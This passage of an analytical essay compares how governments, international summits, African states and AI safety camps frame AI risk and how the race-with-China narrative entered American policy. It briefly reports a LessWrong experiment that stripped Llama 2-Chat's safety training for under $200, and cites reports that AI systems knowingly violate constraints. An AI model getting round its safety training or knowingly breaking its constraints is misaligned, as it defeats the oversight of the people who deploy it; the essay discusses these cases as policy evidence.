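Essays by Chinese academics do not state government policy. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls the race narrative "deeply misleading". Xiao argues that AI development still depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source work that cross borders. Xiao also argues that a race rewards speed over safety and makes each side see the other's precautions as hostile moves.

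Xiao raises a danger that neither Biden nor Vance mentioned. An AI system may malfunction in a way that looks like an attack, and it may act so fast that officials have little time to find out whether it was one. Officials who distrust the other country are more likely to assume it was deliberate. Mistrust can therefore turn an accident into a crisis even without superintelligence or an AI that has its own goals.

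In the essay, Xiao proposes small steps: exchanges on how to test models, exercises in which both sides practise responding to AI failures, agreement on terms, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xiao wants to manage shared risks separately from competition over capabilities. This is hard because a test that shows whether a model can design a weapon also shows how capable the model is. An incident channel requires much less disclosure, so it is probably the easier place to start.

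Xiao partly accepts the shared-danger hypothesis but treats lack of trust as the main obstacle to cooperation. State media are a third kind of Chinese source. Their editors follow the Communist Party's guidance, but an editorial does not commit any ministry to a policy.

### Rules in Europe and a new name in Britain

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI by the risk it poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on those who make or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and policing. It adds few or no duties for most other AI. The Act assigns responsibility more precisely than the American or Chinese texts because it gives separate obligations to the company that provides a system and the organization that uses it.

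General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because nobody knows in advance what people will use them for. The Act therefore adds duties for the most capable ones, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The Act also contains part of the loss-of-control narrative, though people often associate the law with discrimination and privacy. Its preamble mentions the risks of models copying themselves and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

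The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025 after the Act, presents AI as a race, which the Act does not. In the plan, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, the Commission committed itself to making Europe a global leader in AI and stressed competitiveness.

Britain created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

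The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the British government wanted to please the US government. The institute had focused on severe risks from the start, so the new name changed its research less than headlines implied. It also continued to work on systems that break rules. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report from the institute, alongside reports from OpenAI and the evaluation group METR, as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate constraints. The change narrowed the institute's remit, mostly by leaving out concerns central to the present-harms narrative.

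| Official text | Danger | Cause | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 | Discrimination, job loss, weapons, models that evade control | Irresponsible use of AI | Developers and federal agencies | Tests and reports to the government |
| US speech and plan, 2025 | Loss of American dominance, censorship, theft | Heavy regulation, hostile regimes | Federal government, with private companies in the lead | Fewer rules, more construction, export controls |
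| China's plan, 2017 | Falling behind, social disruption | Foreign competition, an uncertain technology | The Chinese state | State-led development with ethical and legal limits |
| China's proposals since 2023 | Unequal access, misuse, loss of human control | Exclusive groups of countries, weak global rules | All governments | International rules and shared technology |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Harm to health, safety and rights | Risky uses and very capable models | Companies that provide AI, organizations that use it | Bans and duties graded by risk |
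| UK institute since 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Malicious users, highly capable models | The state, working with developers | Testing and research |

The American texts of 2023 and 2025 differ more from each other than the American and European texts of 2023 and 2024 do. America's rivalry with China continued throughout, so national interest alone cannot explain which story a government tells.

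### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At a series of summits, governments were asked to agree on a single text. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They placed a particularly strong responsibility on developers and agreed to study the risks together. The declaration also contains the phrase about unintended issues of control that later appeared in the AI Act. Wording agreed at a summit can evidently enter binding law, at least where officials are already drafting one.

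At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. Yet Seoul produced the most specific safety promise of the series. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But the companies set their own levels, and no government could punish a company for breaking its promise.

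France called the third meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Macron's themes were innovation, investment, sustainability and wide access, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The Associated Press reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) that French organizers hoped to attract investment to Europe. Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security.

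India named the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and organized it around people, planet and progress. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science and access to computing power. At the Seoul summit, developers had voluntarily promised to withhold dangerous models. In New Delhi, their voluntary promises concerned publishing aggregated data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

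The older promises did not expire. Better data on how AI is used could also help governments plan for job losses. Part of the shift in the summits' language reflects the hosts' interests. Britain wanted a role in safety research, France wanted data centres, and India wanted developing countries to share in the benefits. Four hosts with different interests would have produced different wording even if nobody's estimate of the danger had changed. Reading the summit titles as a record of declining concern is risky without knowing what the delegations privately believed.

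The summits give the shared-danger hypothesis limited support. America and China signed the same description of a catastrophe, which many observers of their rivalry would have thought unlikely. But signing required almost nothing of them, since neither agreed to slow development. At the third summit, China signed a text about access, while Vance warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

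### African strategies put development first

The countries at the centre of the contest do not speak for the rest, most of which buy AI from abroad. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, examined how African governments present the technology. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made from 2023 to 2026 by the African Union and ten states: Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco and Uganda. They also read the strategies or policy frameworks of the African Union and thirteen countries: the same ten without Uganda, plus Senegal, Egypt, Benin and Mauritania. Their introduction says twelve countries, but they list and code thirteen.

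The AI strategies of thirteen African countries were coded for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and institutional detail. All thirteen scored high on development. On safety, two scored high (Nigeria and Morocco), four medium-high (Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda), one medium (South Africa) and six low (Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania). The tone was enthusiastic in four strategies and cautious in two, those of South Africa and Morocco. The other seven treated AI as a development tool that needs management.

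Iluobe and Selvan sorted governments into three groups based on their speeches and statements. Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda were "Development Champions", which say little about risk. South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and the African Union were "Governance Advocates", which stress ethics and regulation. Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda were "Strategic Balancers", which fall between the other two groups. It helps to consider strategies separately from public statements because the two can differ. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its public statements scored low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that his country's slumber worries him more than AI does.

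In most of these texts, the governments' main fear is missing out. Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's hub. As in the race narrative, these governments fear falling behind, but they don't describe a rival to defeat or talk of dominance. When the strategies discuss risk, they concentrate on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Kenya's also names data colonialism and the power of large platforms, which puts part of the blame on foreign companies. Iluobe and Selvan found little in the strategies about concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable models.

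One explanation is that poor countries reasonably treat AI safety as a luxury until they have electricity, schools and clinics. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived, and that early choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. The first point supports attention to risks that the strategies already emphasize. It is a weaker reason for Zambia to spend scarce staff on misaligned superintelligence, which the country could hardly prevent. Their better argument is that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so people elsewhere are designing tests that may not suit African languages or infrastructure.

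The finding that development comes first is probably robust because it holds for every strategy. The safety scores deserve more caution because Iluobe and Selvan report no check of whether a second reader would assign the same codes, and they combine near-term and long-term risks in a single score. They also left out some material because of language, and, as they point out, a strategy's ambitions may exceed what its government can carry out.

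### Is China racing towards AGI?

The American race narrative depends on a claim about China that has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, that China competes with the United States in AI, is plainly true, since China announced this in its 2017 plan. The strong form is that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first to gain a lasting advantage over the United States. There is little public evidence that it has this intention.

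In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues expressed doubts that China was racing to superintelligence, partly because they saw none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and partly because of what China says and does in public. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race was built and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". China's public record can't rule out a secret programme, though, because a government running one would also say little about it.

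China's domestic AI plans focus mostly on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It sets no date for AGI. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would have reason to put scarce chips into the largest training runs, and less reason to set targets for the use of smart devices.

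Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the goal beyond AGI. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Corporate ambition and state policy are distinct, but less so in China than in America. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies towards core technologies, including AI. If the leadership decided that AGI was urgent, it could push companies again.

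Spending is hard to interpret. In Paris, Vance, who was promoting his own country, said that over half of the roughly $700 billion the world might spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States. Alibaba, one of China's largest investors, pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years from 2025. Lower Chinese spending would fit a government that cares mainly about adoption, but it would also fit one that wants to race and can't buy enough advanced chips because of American export controls.

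The capability gap also cannot show why Chinese developers build models. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the difference in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from a 2025 report, and several generations of models have appeared since, so it is weak evidence about the gap today. Even if the gap is still small, that shows only that Chinese developers are capable. A country could stay close behind by copying published methods, then use the results in factories and hospitals. The small gap does weaken the strong race narrative's claim that a leader could easily keep its advantage.

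Adopting AI widely is also compatible with pursuing AGI. The engineers, electricity and data centres that put AI into Chinese factories could later serve a crash programme to build AGI, so a correct reading of China's intentions in 2026 might soon be out of date. This is a stronger reason to watch how China allocates its computing power than to assume it has already decided to race.

American policy does not consistently match the strong claim that a few months' lead in superintelligence would decide the century. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That would be a strange decision for officials who believed the claim. The decision makes more sense if they are competing to have the world run on American technology, which is how Rubio described the goal when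 the White House released its plan.

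## How safety communities and their opponents argue

Safety researchers and their critics cannot pass laws, and most of them do not build frontier models, so they depend on persuasion more than governments and companies do. Some have set out their whole position in a manifesto, which makes the camps easy to compare but may make the comparison too simple.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps on four dimensions. *The Problem* (2025) represents people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the researchers call the largest and most established organization of its kind. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The researchers chose an individual's text because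 formal accelerationist organizations are rare. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who study the harms AI already does.

| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly limit superintelligence | Abundance through continual growth | Communities shape technology and refuse harmful systems |
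| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and misaligned AI would harm everyone | Entrepreneurs lead and markets spread the gains | Marginalised people share in decisions and receive pay for helping with research |
| Role of science and technology | AI takes over research and outpaces human understanding | Technology can solve any material problem | Research serves community needs, and not building is an option |
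| Human agency | A narrow chance to create an international "off switch" | Strong, if governments leave builders alone | Strong, if communities organise |

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. This is a weak kind of determinism, since almost any urgent warning would qualify. A doctor who says that a patient will die without surgery is not a fatalist, and MIRI wants an off switch because it thinks people could still use one.

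MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR disagree about who has the right to act. MIRI relies on governments working together, Andreessen on markets, and DAIR on the people AI affects. They would still disagree about this even if they agreed on how dangerous AI is.

Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves prefer a pragmatic approach, in which governments record the harms AI causes, test policies on a small scale and give victims a way to seek redress. They acknowledge the objection that a catastrophic failure might leave nobody able to learn from it. They reply that most AI failures today are small enough to observe and correct, but leave open whether this will remain true.

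Three texts are weak evidence of what three communities think, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. MIRI is at the severe end of a safety community that also includes Anthropic employees, and Andreessen is only one investor. DAIR's text is about how to conduct research fairly, so it contains few forecasts to compare with MIRI's, and some of the contrast between the two comes from their different purposes. Manifestos also state positions in their least compromising form.

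### LessWrong and the open letters of 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety theorist behind MIRI, founded the online forum LessWrong, where much of the loss-of-control narrative took shape. Researchers gathered 884 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

The researchers first read a sample of posts and found two kinds of worry. Abstract posts used philosophical reasoning about future systems, such as a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Tangible posts were about people who might use existing models to make malware or bombs, and they relied more on experiments. One tangible post described how its writers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B model with one graphics processor and less than $200.

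To measure the balance between the two, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences of each kind and used software to calculate which set each post resembled more. Tangible posts rose from 28.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards. A smaller shift in the same direction followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The software matched the agreed verdict of human readers on 85% of 40 test posts.

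The direction of the shift is believable, but its size is uncertain. One of the tangible example sentences mentioned ChatGPT, so later posts may have scored as tangible partly because they included that name, which nobody had used before. Abstract posts remained the majority.

The researchers concluded that the forum was a single community because up to 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds. That figure is hard to accept because the original collection had 901 posts by 454 authors, about two each, so nearly every author would have had to write one of each kind. Human readers often struggled to classify posts because so many mixed the two worries, which is better evidence for a single community.

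While forum members argued at length, safety organizations tried much shorter public appeals. On March 22, 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter mentioned loss of control, but also some of its critics' concerns, such as propaganda and lost jobs. Even so, Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, and three co-authors replied that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected exploited workers and concentrated power. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little.

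On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, though they ran companies that the March letter had asked to stop.

The statement could attract such varied signatories because it contains only part of a narrative. It names a danger but no cause, culprit or policy. Someone worried about bombs could sign it alongside someone worried about superintelligence, and so could an executive who intended to keep building AI. It is therefore good evidence of widespread concern, but not of agreement about what to do. Employees of AI companies were more specific in July 2026, when they asked for tools to pace development.

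Opponents on both sides responded within a month. Andreessen published an essay on June 6 attacking the "hysterical fear and paranoia" of the public conversation, and *Nature* published an editorial against talk of doomsday later in June.

### Facts and values

Whether safety communities and their opponents disagree about facts or values affects how their dispute could end. Better evidence may settle a disagreement about facts, but people who disagree about values usually have to bargain or outvote the other side.

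*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) studied arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose host interviews AI researchers, executives and others for two or three hours at a time. The researchers collected transcripts of 463 episodes up to April 2025. They used two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to break down the speakers' arguments separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, to compare the results and produce a final version. This yielded 1,719 chains of reasoning about AI, from which they kept 1,130 conclusions about its risks and effects. They have since extended the work to episode 493, bringing the total to 1,943 conclusions.

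Each chain leads from premises to a conclusion. The models sorted the premises into five types:

- current facts, such as "crime has increased by 5%";
- forecasts of what will happen;
- causal claims, such as "more police patrols will reduce crime";
- definitions;
- evaluations, such as "public safety matters more than privacy".

Truong and colleagues also supplied premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. They could then pair an optimist with a pessimist on the same topic and look for where the two arguments diverged.

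Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on the podcast that scenarios of sudden extinction are implausible. He said that AI will become more capable gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that society will improve its safeguards along the way, as engineers did over decades with jet engines. The models added the unstated premise that AI safety will develop like safety in other complex technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who concluded that nobody can adequately control superintelligent AI, could accept everything LeCun said about jet engines and still reject that premise.

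Truong and colleagues found that this split was typical. On extinction, the sides disagree about whether advanced AI will develop properties its designers cannot foresee. On employment, they disagree about whether earlier waves of automation, which destroyed many jobs but also created many, are a guide to AI. In both debates, people differ mainly over how far they think humans can predict and control what they build, and there is not much disagreement about moral values.

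The method seems to capture arguments fairly well. Two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 summaries on their own and then examined the models' versions. Both accepted without reservation 196 of 200 chains from the models' June 2026 output.

The finding about values is less secure, because it depends on who appears on the podcast. Academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men. The study compares optimists and pessimists about AI's future, whereas DAIR disagrees with both about who should decide what gets built. Speakers may also leave out values that seem obvious to them. For example, two people who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% can disagree about whether that is acceptable, which is a moral disagreement even if neither mentions morality.

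Discussion does not always settle a factual dispute. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had two groups who disagreed about AI risk, 22 people in all, spend weeks examining each other's reasons. At the end, the groups' typical estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 still differed by more than a factor of 100. They disagreed mostly about events that had not happened yet, so there was little evidence to persuade either side.

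### Andreessen's case for winning

Andreessen made the accelerationists' strongest argument about danger in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the "single greatest risk" of AI is that China, rather than the West, will win global dominance in it.

Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a technology that people own and control like any other, and dismisses the idea that software will come to life and decide to kill everyone. On the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, he calls developing AI a moral obligation because he expects its benefits to match or exceed those of electricity. If he is right, delay would forgo large benefits without preventing a catastrophe.

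Whoever owns an AI system, however, can use it for their own ends. Andreessen expects the Chinese Communist Party to spread its version of AI abroad through the 5G networks it powers, its Belt and Road loans, and consumer apps such as TikTok. A country that depends on those systems might find them hard to replace. The danger would exist even without superintelligence, and people can already see how the Chinese state uses digital surveillance at home. A safety campaigner who asks only Western companies to slow down has to explain why this would not help China.

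His remedy is to develop AI quickly. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarizes his plan: large companies and start-ups should build aggressively without government interference, open-source AI should spread freely, and false claims of risk should not help a few companies win a protected cartel. Anjney Midha, a partner at his firm, made a more commercial argument in Semafor's *The US must win the AI race* (2025). Midha thought people around the world would choose American AI as long as it was the best, just as a billion people in India use WhatsApp.

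Safety researchers dispute the first step, that ownership brings control. MIRI points out that leading companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are economically useful. Oldenburg and Papyshev read MIRI as expecting that whoever builds superintelligence would hold enormous power only briefly before it passed to the system itself. In that case, it would matter little whether an American or a Chinese company had built the system.

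If Chinese dominance is the greatest risk, as Andreessen argues, his plan to publish the best Western models freely is an odd way to prevent it, since Chinese developers can download them too. The LessWrong experiment with Llama 2 also shows that a publisher cannot count on a model's safety training staying in place. Andreessen could answer that open models make other countries dependent on Western technology and stop a few companies from controlling it. It is reasonable to consider those benefits, but publishing the models would still help a rival to some extent.

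As with the strong race narrative, the central disagreement is over whether people can control advanced AI. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen has said that mentioning China in Washington makes for "a completely different conversation". Mentioning China may have that effect, but it does not show whether people can control advanced AI.

### Whose safety?

Critical scholars object to the word "safety" itself. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) compares two American texts that use it differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination and other harms from ordinary use as failures of safety. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, focused on models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A hiring program that rejects women could count as safe under the bill but not under the Blueprint, and a chatbot that meets the Blueprint's standard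 could still help someone build a weapon.

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether an abusive partner's explicit deepfakes are not "existential" for the woman he threatens. Wang interprets this as asking "safety for whom?" Safety researchers usually answer "humanity", but in practice a small number of people speak for humanity and decide which dangers deserve money and laws. Automated hiring and welfare systems can harm women and minorities even when they work as intended, so tests that look only for malfunctions will miss this harm.

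Noema applies the same objection to "alignment", the safety community's term for making AI do what people want. People who treat alignment as the central problem assume that superhuman AI will arrive and that the difficulty is technical. With those assumptions, they may never ask whether companies should build such AI, or who would have the authority to refuse.

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price defends people who worry about extinction. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing one heart attack is so dangerous. Critics who want to set aside the risk of extinction therefore need far stronger evidence than those who want to take it seriously.

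Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100. For AI, he suggests a much stricter limit, no higher than the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights. Even at that level, a risk of killing all eight billion people would mean 800 expected deaths.

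One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities leading scientists give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That reply is fair if the estimates are meaningful, but they rest on judgment rather than a record of past cases, and experts disagree enormously about them. The same reasoning also applies to other catastrophes, so Andreessen could use it to argue that lasting worldwide authoritarian rule deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

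Price makes a good case that *Nature* was wrong to dismiss extinction as fearmongering. But Harris and Wang are asking who gets to weigh extinction against other harms. That question remains even if extinction is possible, and a rule about probabilities cannot settle it. Price agrees that a community concerned with AI's risks should include people who work on short-term harms, and sees no reason why people should not care about both. Experiments are needed to determine whether warnings of extinction distract an audience from present harms.

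### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

The camps might still support some of the same policies even if they cannot settle their differences. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed this to researchers worried about AI's near-term harms and those worried about its long-term dangers. They borrowed the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits disputes that cannot be resolved soon but involve an urgent practical problem. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters did not share a single theory of why people have rights.

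Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as a set of interest groups and ignore it. They mention nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced a complicated subject to a caricature. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s did better. They agreed on concrete goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The two cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, because they differed in more than unity. Stix and Maas also warned that a rival story about competition and arms races might take hold first, and five years later that warning looks sound.

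Wang interprets President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, as the work of groups with different ideas of safety. These groups broadly agreed, but the order did not give their concerns equal weight. Noema objects that the order's strongest obligations concern the largest models, not discrimination or labour.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. People who fear biological weapons and people who distrust corporate secrecy can both want those rules. But the rules are also much lighter than the ones he vetoed, and the law may have succeeded for that reason rather than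 because the two groups formed an alliance.

The clearest success was blocking a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025. Child-safety campaigners, musicians, state attorneys general and AI safety groups had all opposed the limit for their own reasons, and they didn't have to agree on how states should regulate AI. People as different as AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, but no government has adopted the prohibition.

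People with different reasons seem to agree most easily on disclosure, or on stopping a proposal they all dislike. They find it harder to agree when one camp sees another's remedy as dangerous. Requiring a licence to train frontier models might reassure MIRI, but DAIR would have reason to fear that it would give more power to governments and the largest companies.

The approach can also join safety researchers to people who want to win the race. Wang gives restrictions on chip exports as an example. Officials who want to stay ahead of China can support them, as can people who want fewer actors to have dangerous models. But the restrictions may also worsen the rivalry that makes an AI catastrophe more likely, and allies who never discuss their reasons have no occasion to notice this. The alliance also ends once those reasons lead its members to want different policies. The US government has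 already loosened its chip controls without giving up the goal of winning, while the danger that safety researchers wanted to limit remains.

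## How the race story entered American policy

Presidents Biden and Trump adopted very different AI policies, but both said America had to stay ahead of China. Critics of the industry think technology companies taught Washington to see AI as a race. Officials may instead have believed in the rivalry first, and companies may have told them what they wanted to hear. Speeches, lobbying documents and careers help distinguish these explanations but rarely settle which is right.

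### What documents can show about influence

Researchers cannot observe what American policy would have been without lobbying, so they look for indirect evidence of influence. They check who made an argument first and whether phrases from a company's letter later appear in a law, which would suggest that somebody copied them. They also track who moved between companies, research institutes and government, who gave money to whom, and who got meetings.

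All of these traces can have other causes. A company and an official may react to the same Chinese plan, the company a little sooner. Two documents may take a phrase from a third. A government that already wants to compete with China will hire people who agree, and a foundation will pay for research by people whose views it likes. Access to officials can also fail to persuade them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

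Several pieces of evidence that point the same way are more convincing than one, especially if officials changed their position after hearing the argument. A lobbyist's draft that reappeared in a bill would be stronger evidence, as would private notes in which an official explained a change of mind. Most public evidence on AI is weaker than that.

### From Zuckerberg's testimony to the chip controls

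The sequence of events here comes from a Transformer article based on *When the Chips Are Down*, a working paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim posted on SSRN in April 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned about the race narrative since 2018, and Hashim edits Transformer. A resident journalist at the Tarbell Center wrote the article. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks and until recently called Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center. In this account, the foundation also funded people who spread the race narrative.

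Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He called Chinese technology companies a "real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind them. His notes for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes are unusually good evidence of intent because they show that Facebook had prepared this argument before any senator raised the idea of a breakup, though they don't show that it persuaded any senator.

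*AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, follows the race argument through later debates. It describes the race with China as one of the main arguments that opponents used against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. None of these became law. But Congress passes few of the bills it considers, and lawmakers had other reasons to disagree about privacy and antitrust, so the failures are weak evidence of how much the China argument mattered.

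Defence officials and contractors were using the argument too. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America, and that the country that adopted new technology for warfare fastest would win. Scale got a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

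In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, said that China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans. Former Google head Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. It recommended more money for research, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

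In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces much of the work on the controls to a few people whose careers overlapped at the White House science office and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan also went on to advise the White House on technology.

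This is the strongest link in the account because the recommendation, the people and the policy are all consistent with one another. But the link runs mainly to researchers and a government commission. Silicon Valley's companies wanted different things in 2022, and those that sold chips lost out when the controls closed a large market to American chip companies.

### How safety-minded people helped

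Open Philanthropy had funded both CSET and RAND. It also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

These connections help explain how ideas from the safety community reached officials. After ChatGPT appeared, some in the administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Safety researchers had long discussed those possibilities as reasons for caution, but combined with an existing rivalry, they became reasons to hold China back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar change slightly earlier, in 2021 and 2022, when concern about anyone misusing advanced AI narrowed to concern about China.

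The absorption hypothesis predicts this, since officials seem to have fitted a warning about the technology into a rivalry they already had. Some of those involved would reject that description. Someone who fears that AI could escape human control may want fewer countries to have the chips to build it, and may see chip controls as a way to gain time. Amodei supports the controls as part of his entente strategy, citing both the rivalry and the risk of losing control. Either concern could lead to the same policy, so its adoption doesn't show which one led to it.

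### The turn to deregulation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The timing makes it very unlikely that R1 caused the decision. Sacks was using the race to justify a decision Trump had already made, and researchers who looked only at his statement could easily think the justification came first.

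Several of the administration's AI and science advisers had close ties to the industry. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another AI adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The money may have bought goodwill, but a particular decision would be hard to trace to any of these donors, because they disagreed about policy and together supplied only $6 million of the record $239 million the fund raised.

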